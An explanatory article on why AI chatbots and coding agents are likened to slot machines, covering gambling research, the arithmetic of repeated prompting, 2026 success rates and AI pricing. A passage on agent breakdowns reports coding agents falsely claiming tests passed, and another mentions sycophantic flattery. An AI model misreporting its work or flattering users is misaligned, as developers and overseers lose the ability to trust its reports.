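# Why AI products are compared to slot machines, and where the comparison holds or breaks

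## Slot machines, AI products and the claims that liken them

A slot machine is a gambling device on which a player stakes money and presses a button or touches a screen, and chance determines whether the machine pays anything back. Since 2025, some programmers, writers and researchers have compared AI products, especially chatbots and tools that write software on request, to slot machines. They describe a person who types a request, waits, gets a result that may be excellent or useless, and wants to try again, while the company behind the product may profit from each attempt.

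The claims about slot machines rest on decades of research and on manufacturers' design documents. The claims about AI products are recent, and the people who compare them to slot machines do not all mean the same thing.

### How a slot machine works and earns

Modern slot machines are computers. In North America, a random number generator determines the result of every spin, and the reels, whether physical or drawn on a screen, only display it. Much of what outsiders know about how these games work comes from *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play* (Harrigan and Dixon, 2009). Harrigan and Dixon, researchers at the University of Waterloo, used a freedom-of-information law to get design documents for four games in use in Ontario, Canada, and then played the games for about 60 hours. They note that British machines have a device that tracks the payout ratio and adjusts the odds to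 keep it near a target. North American machines don't, so a losing streak does not make a win more likely.

Psychologists call a pattern in which reward comes after an unpredictable number of actions a variable-ratio schedule. *Your Book Review*, a reader's essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the psychologist B. F. Skinner's classic demonstration. Rats that got one food pellet for every press of a lever pressed it when they were hungry, while rats that got none, one or many pellets at random kept pressing. On one version of Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, a video slot in the Ontario documents, a player who bets on a single line gets some payout on 5.25 percent of spins, or about one in nineteen, but the next payout may come after two spins or after sixty.

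Over many bets, a slot machine's income becomes predictable for its owner. The hold, or house edge, is the share of each bet that a machine keeps on average, and the rest is its payback percentage. The National Indian Gaming Commission's *Understanding Your Slot Reports*, a training guide from the US regulator of tribal casinos, separates the theoretical hold, which the game's software sets, from the actual hold over a given period. Suppose a player bets $1 a spin on a machine with a 10 percent hold and plays 600 spins in an hour. The bets total $600, and the player loses $60 on average, though a given hour may end with a profit. The player doesn't need to bring $600, because most of the bets are made with money the machine has just paid out.

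A hold of 10 percent is on the high side for Nevada but not unusual. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Monthly Revenue Report* (2026) gives a hold of 7.10 percent for all the state's slot machines in the twelve months to July 2026, with 8.78 percent on penny machines and 6.22 percent on dollar machines. On the Las Vegas Strip, penny machines held 10.79 percent in 2025, according to *Nevada Gaming Win 2025*, a summary from the University Libraries at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. The statewide average rose from 5.72 percent in 2004 to 7.15 percent in 2025, according to The Independent.

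For speed, Harrigan and Dixon timed play with a watch and got one spin every six seconds on games with physical reels, which is 600 an hour, and one every three seconds on video slots, which is 1,200. Players who press the button a second time to stop the reels early can halve that again. At $1 a spin, the hourly cost of continuous play then looks like this:

| Machine | Hold | Spins an hour | Average loss an hour |
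|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10% | 600 | $60.00 |
| Nevada dollar machines | 6.22% | 600 | $37.32 |
| Lobstermania, most generous version | 3.8% | 1,200 | $45.60 |
| Lobstermania, least generous version | 15% | 1,200 | $180.00 |

The last two rows are versions of the same game, Lobstermania, which Ontario approved with paybacks from 85 to 96.2 percent. A player would have trouble telling them apart because the chance of a payout on each line barely changes (4.9 against 5.2 percent). A team led by UNLV tested this in a casino in suburban Sydney with pairs of otherwise identical games set to different paybacks, and found that players did not detect the difference.

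Faster play applies the hold to more bets in the same amount of time, and it also changes what playing is like. Natasha Dow Schüll's *Addiction by Design* (2012), an anthropological study of machine gambling in Las Vegas based on years of interviews with gamblers and game designers, describes betting with no wait for a dealer, a horse race or a roulette wheel. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) reviewed eleven studies and found that gamblers consistently preferred faster games, but the effects on how long they played and how much they bet were less consistent.

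A near miss is a losing result that looks close to a win, such as two jackpot symbols on the payline, the row that determines wins, with the third just above or below it. Some near misses happen by chance, and designers create others. On Double Diamond Deluxe, the player sees reels with a limited number of stops, usually 22 on machines of this kind, but the software draws from a "virtual" reel of 72 stops and maps each one onto a visible stop. If many virtual stops map to the blanks beside the jackpot symbol, that symbol lands just off the payline far more often than it would if every visible stop were equally likely. Lobstermania gets a similar effect by putting fewer lobsters on the first reel. Its bonus round needs a lobster on each of the first three reels, which carry two, five and six lobsters respectively, so players often see lobsters on the second and third reels but not the first.

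Skinner had already noted that almost hitting the jackpot makes a person more likely to keep playing, and that this encouragement "costs the owner of the device nothing". Barton, Yazdani and colleagues quote the remark in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (2017), a review of 51 studies, and report that the Australian state of Queensland has banned the deliberate design of near misses.

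A loss disguised as a win is a result that pays back less than the bet but comes with the sounds and animations of a win. If a player bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back, the machine plays its winning tune even though the player has lost 5 cents. Harrigan and Dixon used a computer to go through all 259,440,000 possible outcomes of one version of Lobstermania. A player who bets on all 15 lines gets some payout on 33.52 percent of spins, and 60.73 percent of those payouts are smaller than the bet, so about one spin in five is a loss disguised as a win.

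*Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Stange and colleagues, 2017) shows the effect on a session with two test games built for an experiment. Both games took 20 cents a spin and paid back 92.4 percent. Over 250 spins, the one-line game gave 237 plain losses and 13 wins, which averaged $3.55. The twenty-line game gave 168 plain losses, 49 losses disguised as wins and 33 real wins, which averaged $1.23. The twenty-line game therefore gave celebratory feedback on 82 spins, compared with 13 in the one-line game.

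Designers want that smoother ride because a long session at a small house edge earns more than a short one at a large edge. The gambling industry calls the length of time a player stays at a machine "time on device", and Schüll heard panellists at trade shows openly discuss increasing it. In a 2013 article for the magazine *Risk&Regulation* she describes "dribble-feed" games, which take a player's money slowly and return a steady flow of small wins. One designer told her that the best customers "want to be totally absorbed, get into a rhythm". In the twelve months to July 2026 Nevada's casinos won $10.9 billion from slot machine players, about two thirds of their gambling winnings.

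By the estimates Schüll collects, problem gamblers supply 30 to 60 percent of gambling revenue, though pathological and problem gamblers together make up about 4 to 6 percent of the general population. The American Gaming Association, the industry's lobby group, holds that addiction lies in people, not machines. Schüll argues that it grows out of repeated contact between the two, as drug addiction does, so the machine's design matters. She cites a study in which regular players of video gambling devices became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers. The gap could partly reflect who chooses these machines rather than what the machines do. But the industry's own conferences had panels on how to keep people playing longer, which is hard to reconcile with the view that design makes no difference.

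Her interviews also complicate the popular view that random reward keeps people gambling. Mollie, a hotel reservationist who spent whole pay cheques on video poker, told her, "I'm not playing to win." She played to stay in what gamblers call the machine zone, a trance in which nothing else matters, and she put her winnings straight back in. Another gambler, Sharon, described the machine as one of the few places where she felt certain of anything. If people like them are typical of heavy players, unpredictable reward may better explain why people start gambling than why they cannot stop.

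### The AI products in question

Critics apply the comparison to three kinds of product. General chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, answer questions and help with writing, study and work. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer chatbots for friendship, romance or role-play. Coding agents write, run and correct software with little step-by-step direction. Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* names Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw as the popular ones and describes a routine in which the developer prompts, watches, reviews and prompts again. The three differ in what counts as a win. A chatbot user wants a correct or useful answer, a programmer wants a program that works, and a person talking to a companion wants, roughly, to feel heard.

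The same prompt, meaning the instruction or question a user gives such a system, can bring different answers because of a process that does resemble a random number generator. The underlying language model produces text one token at a time, a token being roughly a short word or part of one. Freethought Blogs' *Aside* (2025) divides the process into two independent systems. The first takes the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability, and the second picks a token according to those probabilities. Cybernetic Studio's *LLMs Unplugged*, an Australian teaching project with small language models that people can run by hand, calls the procedure "just weighted sampling".

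Two settings govern the sampling. The seed fixes the sequence of random values, so a system with the same seed and the same input should in principle produce the same output. The temperature controls how strongly the system favours likely tokens. The system raises each token's original probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. If three candidates have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 78, 20 and 2 percent at 0.5, and about 47, 33 and 19 percent at 2. Each chosen token then joins the text from which the model computes the next probabilities, so one different word early on can change the rest of an answer or program.

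This is randomness in wording, though, and two differently worded answers can both be right. A user may also find results unpredictable for reasons unrelated to sampling, such as a vague prompt or a task beyond the model's ability. A slot machine's manufacturer sets the odds and the player can't improve them during a spin, but an AI user can usually raise the chance of a good answer by writing a clearer prompt or supplying a missing file.

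Schüll has since extended her account from casinos to phone apps. Speaking about social media and games, she told KQED's *What Slot Machines and Apps Have in Common* that four features hold people to a screen: solitude, bottomlessness (no natural stopping point), speed, and teasing (giving people almost what they want). Solitude and bottomlessness carry over easily to chatbots, since people mostly use them alone and a conversation can go on indefinitely. Speed fits less well, since a coding agent may work for many minutes on a single request. A nearly right answer can tease, but that does not show that anyone designed it to.

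### Who made the comparison, and how

In *The Futzing Fraction*, an essay that offers a formula for working out whether AI saves a worker time, the programmer Glyph (2025) argued that people remember using AI the way they remember gambling. Gamblers remember the jackpot and forget the dollars they lost one at a time, and AI users remember the prompt that saved four hours and forget the ten-minute failures before it. He thought AI users were worse off in one respect, because a careful gambler brings a fixed sum of cash, while few people limit the time they spend prompting.

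A day later the writer Cory Doctorow took up the idea in a blog post titled *LLMs are slot-machines*. He added the programmer Reg Braithwaite's point that a vendor charging by the "pull of the handle" has an incentive to give the appearance of progress and less reason to solve the problem in one go.

In April 2026 Quentin Rousseau, co-founder and chief technology officer of the software company Rootly, told Axios that coding agents "operate like slot machines" because one prompt produces working code and then sometimes the agent fails badly. He also made the stronger claim that the tools are addictive by design. Rousseau had lost months of sleep to them, but he calls himself an AI accelerationist, so the complaint does not come only from opponents of the technology.

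Rachel Thomas makes the fullest version of the argument in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026). Thomas, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, says that she works at an AI company, uses AI every day and finds it useful. She criticises "vibe coding", which she defines as creating large quantities of complex AI-generated code, often with the intention that no human will read it. She asks why experienced developers spend weeks frantically building tools that they then hardly use.

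Her answer starts from flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for full absorption in a task. In his account, flow requires a challenge that matches the person's skill and clear feedback on how well they are doing. Gambling can absorb people just as deeply without meeting either condition. Dixon and colleagues call that state dark flow, short for "the dark side of flow", and measure it by asking players how much they agree with statements such as "I lost track of time". In 2014 Csikszentmihalyi spoke of "junk flow", which may begin as flow but turns into an addiction to something that does not help a person grow.

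Thomas argues that vibe coding differs from real flow in the same ways as gambling. Both give misleading signs of success. A screen filling with code and an agent hard at work feel like achievement, as a slot machine's music does, but the bugs and unmaintainable structure come to light days or months later. She likens this to a loss disguised as a win. The match between skill and challenge is also unclear, because expertise helps with these tools but in ways that are hard to predict.

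Another similarity is the false sense of control. The programmer says what to build and chooses among the model's options, and so feels in charge. Thomas argues that those options differ from the ones a programmer working alone would have considered, so choosing among them leads the programmer down paths they would not otherwise have taken. Gamblers have a comparable illusion when they devise systems for roulette.

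The parallels are uneven. When a slot machine returns 15 cents on a 20-cent bet, the player has lost 5 cents, and the manufacturer designed the machine to play music anyway. Whether a piece of generated code is a loss depends on what it cost, what it is for and whether someone fixes it, and no one plants the bugs to keep the programmer busy. Coders also have some control over the result. A roulette player has none, while Thomas grants that skill and good context help a coder. If coders are mistaken about their control, it is because they overestimate an influence they do have.

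Thomas also says that slot machines and language models alike are "explicitly engineered to maximize your psychological reaction". Her evidence on the AI side is that developers tune models to give answers people like, which encourages sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. She describes a known problem fairly, but training a model on what people like is a different aim from keeping them at the screen, and a pleasing answer may well end a session sooner. Equating the two requires further evidence about what companies measure and reward.

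The one measurement in the essay comes from a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Experienced developers using AI tools from early 2025 believed they were working 20 percent faster but were 19 percent slower. Thomas uses this gap to argue that people in junk flow lose the ability to judge their own output. The trial shows that the developers misjudged their speed, but it did not measure whether they were in anything like dark flow.

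Thomas ends the essay with a different gamble, the one people take with their careers. She lists confident forecasts about AI that she says did not come true, including a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90 percent of all code by late 2025. She warns people not to neglect their own skills because of such predictions. This part of the essay has become outdated fastest. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who coined the term "vibe coding", has said that the share of his code that he delegated to AI rose from a fifth to all of it in December 2025. The essay supports its advice to keep learning by arguing that the forecasts were wrong, though the advice doesn't depend on that.

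### Four separate claims

Under the single image of the slot machine, these writers make four claims:

1. Results reward unpredictably. A user cannot tell in advance whether a prompt will bring a good result, and the occasional success draws the user back.
2. Sellers gain from repeated use and design for it, as casinos and manufacturers do with time on device.
3. People use the products against their own interest, for longer or at greater cost than they would choose on reflection.
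4. Users lose on average, so that more use means a larger loss.

All of these claims are true of slot machines, which makes the comparison persuasive. In other cases, one claim can easily be true without another. Anglers get unpredictable rewards, but no company profits when they fail to catch a fish. An electricity supplier earns more when its customers use more, but they aren't gambling. Someone may benefit from a tool on average and still be unable to stop using it late at night.

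Each critic emphasizes a different part of the list. Glyph focuses mostly on unpredictable reward and unnoticed losses. Braithwaite's remark is only about the seller's income, and it applies only where customers pay by use. Rousseau describes unreliable results and addiction but doesn't suggest that he loses overall by using the tools. Thomas is the only one who comes close to asserting all four, and he does so just for vibe coding.

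The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Experiments can show whether people return more often to a source of unpredictable rewards. Prices and company records can provide evidence of the seller's motives. Finding compulsive use, meaning use that a person cannot control and continues despite harm, requires studying the users. The claim about average loss is the hardest to apply to AI products. Slot machine players put in money and get money back, so their average loss can be stated as a percentage of what they bet. Users of an AI product spend money and time and get answers, software or companionship, whose value depends on the user and what they would have done otherwise.

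## The arithmetic of trying again: a spin and a prompt compared

The claim that users lose on average is partly a matter of arithmetic. For a slot machine the sum is short, because the hold gives the share of every bet that the house keeps. Glyph tried to find a comparable figure for AI by counting everything in minutes. He compares the time a person would need to do a task alone with the time the same person spends prompting an AI system until it produces something usable. He calls the ratio the Futzing Fraction, after the American slang word for fiddling about:

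FF = (W + I + C + E) / (P × H)

- W is the average time it takes to write one prompt.
- I is the time the system takes to respond, which counts because a person is waiting.
- C is the time a person spends checking the response.
- E is the price of the response, converted into the working time that the same money would buy.
- P is the probability that a response completes the task, so that the user needs no further prompt.
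- H is the average time a person would need to do the task without AI.

The top of the fraction is the time one try takes. If each try succeeds with probability P, the user needs 1/P tries on average, so dividing by P gives the average time to get the task done. Dividing that by H, the time the task takes by hand, gives a ratio, and the user loses time when it is above 1.

In Glyph's example, a task takes 45 minutes by hand. Writing a prompt takes 5 minutes, the response takes 1, checking it takes 5, and the price equals one second of working time. A try therefore costs 11 minutes. He chose these values to favour AI as heavily as he could, and then varied P:

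| P | Average tries | Average time with AI | FF | Compared with 45 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 22 minutes | 0.49 | 23 minutes saved |
| 1/3 | 3 | 33 minutes | 0.73 | 12 minutes saved |
| 1/4 | 4 | 44 minutes | 0.98 | 1 minute saved |
| 1/5 | 5 | 55 minutes | 1.22 | 10 minutes lost |

The user breaks even when P equals the time a try takes divided by H, which here is about 0.245. This threshold depends heavily on the size of the task. If a try takes 10 minutes and the task would take four hours by hand, the user breaks even with one success in 24 tries, although nobody can properly check four hours' worth of work in a few minutes.

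H can also mislead, as Glyph himself points out. If relying on AI erodes a worker's skills, H rises and the fraction falls, which makes the tool look better. He presents his numbers as a thought experiment, so they show which quantities matter but don't establish that anyone is losing time.

### Why users may misjudge the cost

Glyph doubts that users can estimate P and C from experience, because they remember successes better than failures. He cites the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and salience bias, the tendency to notice whatever is striking.

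In his example, a user spends six hours on ten-minute prompts before one succeeds. That is 36 tries at a four-hour job, for a Futzing Fraction of 1.5. A user who remembers only the last prompt would estimate it at about 0.04.

Glyph says few users set a time limit that would alert them to the loss. To measure P and C, he recommends a "Ulysses pact", a commitment made in advance that a person cannot change later, because people will otherwise adjust figures that look wrong to them.

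He also expects people to underestimate C because readers often judge whether someone knows a subject by how well they use its vocabulary, and a language model has absorbed the vocabulary of every field. The error may also spread to other people. In his example, a junior developer accepts a wrong explanation of the company's software, builds on it, and later goes to a senior colleague, who has to undo the misunderstanding before she can answer the question. From then on, checking time counts double because it takes up two people's time.

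In a post on Pluralistic, Cory Doctorow uses the argument to explain why people's accounts of chatbots differ so much that they could be describing two different products. He adds that programming itself can make people lose track of time. Selective memory probably explains part of the disagreement, and the METR trial, in which developers misjudged their own speed, is consistent with that explanation. But users with different tasks and skills would disagree even if they all remembered perfectly.

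### When another try pays

No rule for when to stop makes playing a slot machine profitable on average. Every spin has the same hold, so the average loss is the hold multiplied by the total amount bet. Suppose a machine has a 10 percent hold and pays something on one spin in 19. A player who bets $1 a spin and always leaves after the first payout makes 19 spins on average and loses $1.90. Doubling the bet after every loss increases the total amount bet, and therefore the average loss. A limit does cap the amount a player can lose.

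A prompt can have a positive expected value, meaning an average gain over many repetitions. At P = 1/2 in Glyph's example, a try has an even chance of saving 45 minutes, so it saves 22.5 minutes on average and takes 11. If the user knew that P was 1/2, ten failures in a row would be no reason to stop, since the eleventh try would have the same chance as the first.

In practice the user doesn't know P, and each failure is evidence about it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tool can solve 80 percent of a user's tasks, with a chance of 1/2 on each try, and can't solve the other 20 percent at all. The user can't tell in advance which kind a task is. As before, a try takes 11 minutes and doing the task by hand takes 45.

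Out of 100 such tasks, the first try completes 40 and leaves 60, of which 40 are solvable. The second try completes 20 and leaves 40, of which 20 are solvable. The third completes 10 and leaves 30, of which 10 are solvable.

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is solvable | Chance that the next try succeeds | Average gain or loss from one more try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.40 | 7 minutes gained |
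| 1 | 67% | 0.33 | 4 minutes gained |
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 | 15 seconds gained |
| 3 | 33% | 0.17 | 3.5 minutes lost |

Another try saves time on average as long as its chance of success is above about 0.245, so the user should stop after the third failure and do the task by hand. Tasks then take 35.5 minutes on average, including those finished by hand. Stopping after two failures gives almost the same average, 35.6 minutes. Allowing ten tries raises it to 48.6 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand from the start.

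Some tasks do seem to be beyond a given tool. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software, and found that 12.4 percent of all the computing effort went on 55 tasks that none of the agents solved. Later models may solve some of them, but a user still has to ask whether a new task is beyond the current model.

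Failures also cluster in real use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 logged sessions from 1,639 code projects, counting a breakdown whenever a developer objected to something the agent had done. After a session with a breakdown, the next session in the same project had one 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.6 percent after a session without one. The cause could be a difficult project or a developer's way of working, but either would mean that a failure helps predict the next session, whereas a losing spin doesn't help predict the next spin.

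Anthropic's data science team has used the gambling comparison as practical advice. *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code* (2025), based on interviews with employees who use the company's coding agent heavily, includes the team's tip to "Treat it like a slot machine". They save their work, let the agent run for 30 minutes, and then either accept the result or start again, since starting over often works better than correcting mistakes. The 30-minute limit is the time budget that Glyph thought users lacked.

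In its current guide to Claude Code, Anthropic advises users who have corrected the agent more than twice on the same problem to clear the conversation and write a better prompt. A first attempt and two failed corrections make three failures, as in the example. By the arithmetic above, the user would then go back to doing the task by hand, but Anthropic, which sells the tool, recommends starting again with it. A better prompt could justify the fresh start if it raises the chance of success enough.

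### Context, skill, checking and hidden faults

The example assumes that the chance of success on a solvable task stays at 1/2, but in a real conversation the model's next answer depends on everything that came before. Bergqvist, Nørgaard and Nelander (2026) tested this in *Prompting Luck* by replacing the random number generator of a simple slot machine with a language model. When the prompt named 10 as a lucky number, 10 made up more than 15 percent of the numbers on the reels, compared with 10.3 percent from an ordinary generator. The results also differed significantly depending on whether the model could see the earlier spins.

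Context from a failed attempt can help the user. Suppose the first failure shows the user that the prompt left out an important file, and adding it raises the chance of success on solvable tasks from 1/2 to 3/4. The second try then has a 0.50 chance of success, up from 0.40 for the first. Context can also do harm, because a model's performance falls as a conversation fills up with failed attempts. Anthropic's teams disagree about which effect is stronger. Its data scientists prefer to start over, while its API team recommends treating the agent as a partner and refining its work step by step.

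In *The danger of glamourizing one shots*, the programmer Scott Hanselman (2026) argues that a second prompt doesn't mean the first one failed, because programming consists of making vague wishes specific, which takes several rounds. A model can produce a copy of Minecraft from one prompt only because the name is enough to specify the game. If he is right, some of the prompts that Glyph counts as retries are work that a programmer would also have done without AI, so they belong in H as well.

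Skill changes the odds too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rate how well each user understood the task. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28 to 33 percent. The comparison holds the type and value of the work constant, but a session that goes well may also make its user look more expert. Glyph's example breaks even at a success rate of about 24 percent, so the novices would lose time and the others would gain it. Verified success is a strict measure, though, and 77 percent of the novices' sessions succeeded at least in part.

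When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19 percent of the time, while other users did so 5 to 7 percent of the time. Anthropic treats this as a sign that experience helps people steer the agent. Giving up may also be the right decision for someone whose next try has a low chance of success. Experience can't raise a slot machine's payback percentage.

Coding agents now also do some of the checking. They can run tests, read the error messages and try again without a new prompt, which led Glyph to call them "self-futzing". If the agent in the example makes up to three attempts by itself, the user writes one prompt and checks one result, and the average time per task falls from 35.5 to 25.5 minutes.

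That calculation assumes that the agent can tell when it has failed. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the agent misreported its own work in 22.6 percent of breakdowns, for instance by saying that tests had passed when they had not. Among breakdowns whose ending was logged, the agent corrected itself in 3 percent, and the developer had to object first in 91 percent. These figures understate self-correction because they exclude mistakes the agent fixed before anyone complained. Breakdowns became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but false reports made up a growing share of them.

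Some faults get past both the agent and the user. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 changes that coding agents had made to popular open-source projects and 5,044 that people had made to the same projects, all of which had passed review. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. The same agent wrote about 70 percent of those fixes, which spares people some repair work but still takes their attention.

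The gap is larger for security faults. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs. Code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security faults per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code written by people. The developers chose which work to hand over entirely, so the kind of project may explain some of the difference. Repeated rounds may add to the problem, since *SlopCodeBench* (2026) found that quality problems accumulate as agents keep extending their own code.

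In the stopping example, suppose one accepted result in five later needs an hour of repair that handwritten code would not have needed. A success is then worth 33 minutes on average instead of 45, and the chance of success needed to break even rises to 0.33. The second try breaks even and the third loses time. Longer checks have a similar effect. If checking takes more than 12 minutes instead of 5, even the first try loses time.

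### Success rates in 2026

When he wrote his essay, Glyph thought that P would start at 50 percent and go down, because people almost always had to prompt more than once. Anthropic's team for reinforcement learning, a method of training models by reward, gave a similar estimate that year, saying that Claude Code succeeded on the first attempt about one third of the time.

Figures from real use in 2026 look better for whole sessions than for single prompts. The developers studied by Baumann and colleagues objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46 percent of their prompts. A model that rated each session's success from 0 to 100 gave 87.5 percent of sessions at least 50, and the average rating was 73.2. But developers may not have logged some of the sessions they abandoned. If these unlogged sessions made up 30 percent of all sessions and counted as zero, the average would fall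 to 51.2.

Benchmarks show how much P depends on the task. SvelteBench sets small, well-defined tasks in the web programming framework Svelte, and 31 of the 246 models it lists succeed on every first try. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses larger tasks and asks whether the result would be good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. SWE-CoWork, which Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, describes, puts agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only some of the requirements, which sometimes conflict. Two leading models appear in all three:

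| Test | Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SvelteBench | Success on the first try | 93.3% | 100% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (Cognition) | Weighted quality score, zero if an essential requirement fails | 45.5% | 42.8% |
| SWE-CoWork (Faisal) | Tests passed | about 63% | about 63% |
| SWE-CoWork (Faisal) | Assignments fully completed | under 8% | under 8% |

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents on ten tasks from the private code of real companies. The best agent, Claude Code with the model Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8 percent of its attempts. General chatbots also succeed less often as the work becomes more complex, according to Anthropic's analysis of a million Claude conversations from November 2025, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

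What counts as success also depends on who is judging. Jason Gorman, who runs a software training company, built a tool for his workshops with Claude Code and needed many rounds before he was satisfied. His colleagues thought that developers who needed fewer tries were better at using the agent. Gorman (2026), in *How Many Tries We Need Using Coding Agents*, suggests that those developers may accept worse results, and compares the director Ed Wood, who rarely filmed a second take, with Stanley Kubrick, who filmed a great many. Two people could therefore report very different values of P for the same tool and task.

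The largest change since 2025 is in the length of the tasks. OpenAI estimated how often coding agents completed its research tasks without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* reports the results for March and October 2026. Since a try pays when it costs less than P × H, the rates also show how many minutes a user could spend on one try and still break even. The table takes H from the middle of each range, three hours and six hours:

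| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Break-even cost of a try | Success in October | Break-even cost of a try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 41 minutes | 46% | 83 minutes |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 47 minutes | 35% | 126 minutes |

At a success rate of 35 percent, 11-minute tries would save only a little time on a 45-minute task. On a six-hour task, the user could spend about two hours per try writing the prompt, waiting and checking the result, and still break even. That rate is an average, and it ranged from 25 percent for writing the code that runs trained models to 79 percent for monitoring training runs.

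Glyph's starting value of 50 percent is therefore too low for small, well-specified tasks, where a first try with his other values would give a Futzing Fraction of about 0.24. On long tasks, even lower success rates than his can be worthwhile if checking takes much less time than doing the work. His warning still applies to assignments like those in SWE-CoWork, where an agent passes most of the tests without finishing the job. At a success rate of 8 percent, a try is worthwhile only if it takes less than 8 percent of the time the work would take by hand, and a user who sees most of the tests pass could easily think the odds are much better.

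## How AI companies are paid, and when they gain from repeated prompts

A user who needs four prompts instead of two loses time, but whether the seller gains from the extra prompts depends on how the user pays. Reg Braithwaite's point about vendors paid by the "pull of the handle" assumes that every prompt brings in money. Cory Doctorow made the same assumption when he quoted Braithwaite on Pluralistic in August 2025 and likened AI companies' business model to a casino's.

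A short formula shows when that is true. Let r be the extra revenue that one prompt brings the seller, c the seller's cost of serving it (a different quantity from Glyph's C, the user's checking time), and P, as before, the chance that a response completes the task. Each prompt earns the seller r − c, and a user who keeps trying needs 1/P prompts on average, so:

profit per solved task = (r − c) / P

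Suppose serving a prompt costs 2 cents. The amounts below are invented to show why it matters whether r is larger or smaller than c.

| How the customer pays | Seller's result per solved task at P = 1/2 | At P = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee (r = 0) | $0.04 lost | $0.08 lost |
| Metered, 5 cents a prompt (r = $0.05) | $0.06 earned | $0.12 earned |
| By result, 10 cents a solved task | $0.06 earned | $0.02 earned |

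A customer on a flat fee pays the same however many prompts they send, so each extra prompt only adds to the seller's costs. Under metered pricing, a drop in reliability that makes customers send twice as many prompts doubles the seller's profit. Of the three payment models, Braithwaite's argument holds only for metered pricing.

Like a metered seller, a casino always gains from more use, and its margin is better. The building, staff and machines cost about the same whether a player makes 600 spins an hour or 1,200, so c is close to zero. But a prompt uses computing power that the seller has to pay for, and a long job for a coding agent uses a lot of it.

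### Flat subscriptions and their limits

Unlike a casino, a company that sells subscriptions at a fixed price can have a reason to limit its heaviest customers. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits on its Claude subscriptions, in a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes. Some customers were running Claude Code around the clock, and one had used the model for tens of thousands of dollars' worth of work on a $200 plan. The weekly limits started on August 28, alongside an existing limit that resets every five hours. Anthropic expected them to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers and estimated that they would allow 40 to 80 hours a week with its Sonnet 4 model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025).

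The losses are large enough to show in company-wide figures. In *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40 percent of the computing power it uses to run its models for customers. By those figures, Anthropic earns about six times as much per unit of computing power from other customers as it does from subscribers.

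Companies accept this because generous plans win customers. Megalaa and colleagues attribute part of a recent surge in the use of Codex to OpenAI's habit of resetting its users' limits early, and report that Anthropic repeatedly withdrew planned cuts to its own plans in response. The r in the formula therefore leaves out the possibility that a customer who gets used to a product now may pay more for it later. That possibility gives companies a reason to want heavy use even at a loss, but not to want failed prompts, which would drive new customers away.

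People with a fixed allowance can also feel pressure to use more, even when the seller gains nothing. Axios reports that Andrej Karpathy, who pays a monthly fee, feels "extremely nervous" when he has tokens left near the end of the month and rushes to use them up. Whatever his reason, the seller pays for the extra tokens.

But companies can sell ways to raise or get past these limits. OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business* lists a Premium seat at $100 to $125 per user per month, with five times the usage of a Standard seat and no five-hour limit. Anthropic sells its subscribers "usage credits" that let them keep working past the limit. When individual subscribers reach the spending cap they set for these credits, Claude Code prompts them to raise or remove the cap within the program. A customer who uses credits moves from the flat-fee row of the table to the metered row,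 possibly in the middle of a task.

One detail of that move favours the seller. Anthropic keeps a subscriber's conversation for an hour in a cache, a temporary store that the model can reread cheaply. Once the subscriber is drawing on usage credits, it keeps the conversation for only five minutes unless they change a setting. Someone who thinks for ten minutes before sending another prompt then pays for the system to process the whole conversation again. Five minutes is also the default for customers who pay by the token directly, so Anthropic may just be applying its normal terms.

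### The move to metered billing

Makers of coding tools have been moving customers towards usage-based pricing since 2025. In June 2025 Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, replaced the 500 requests a month on its Pro plan with $20 of use at API prices, the per-token rates that model companies charge software developers. Cursor's *Clarifying Our Pricing* (2025) explains that the company made the change because the hardest requests had come to cost about ten times as much as simple ones.

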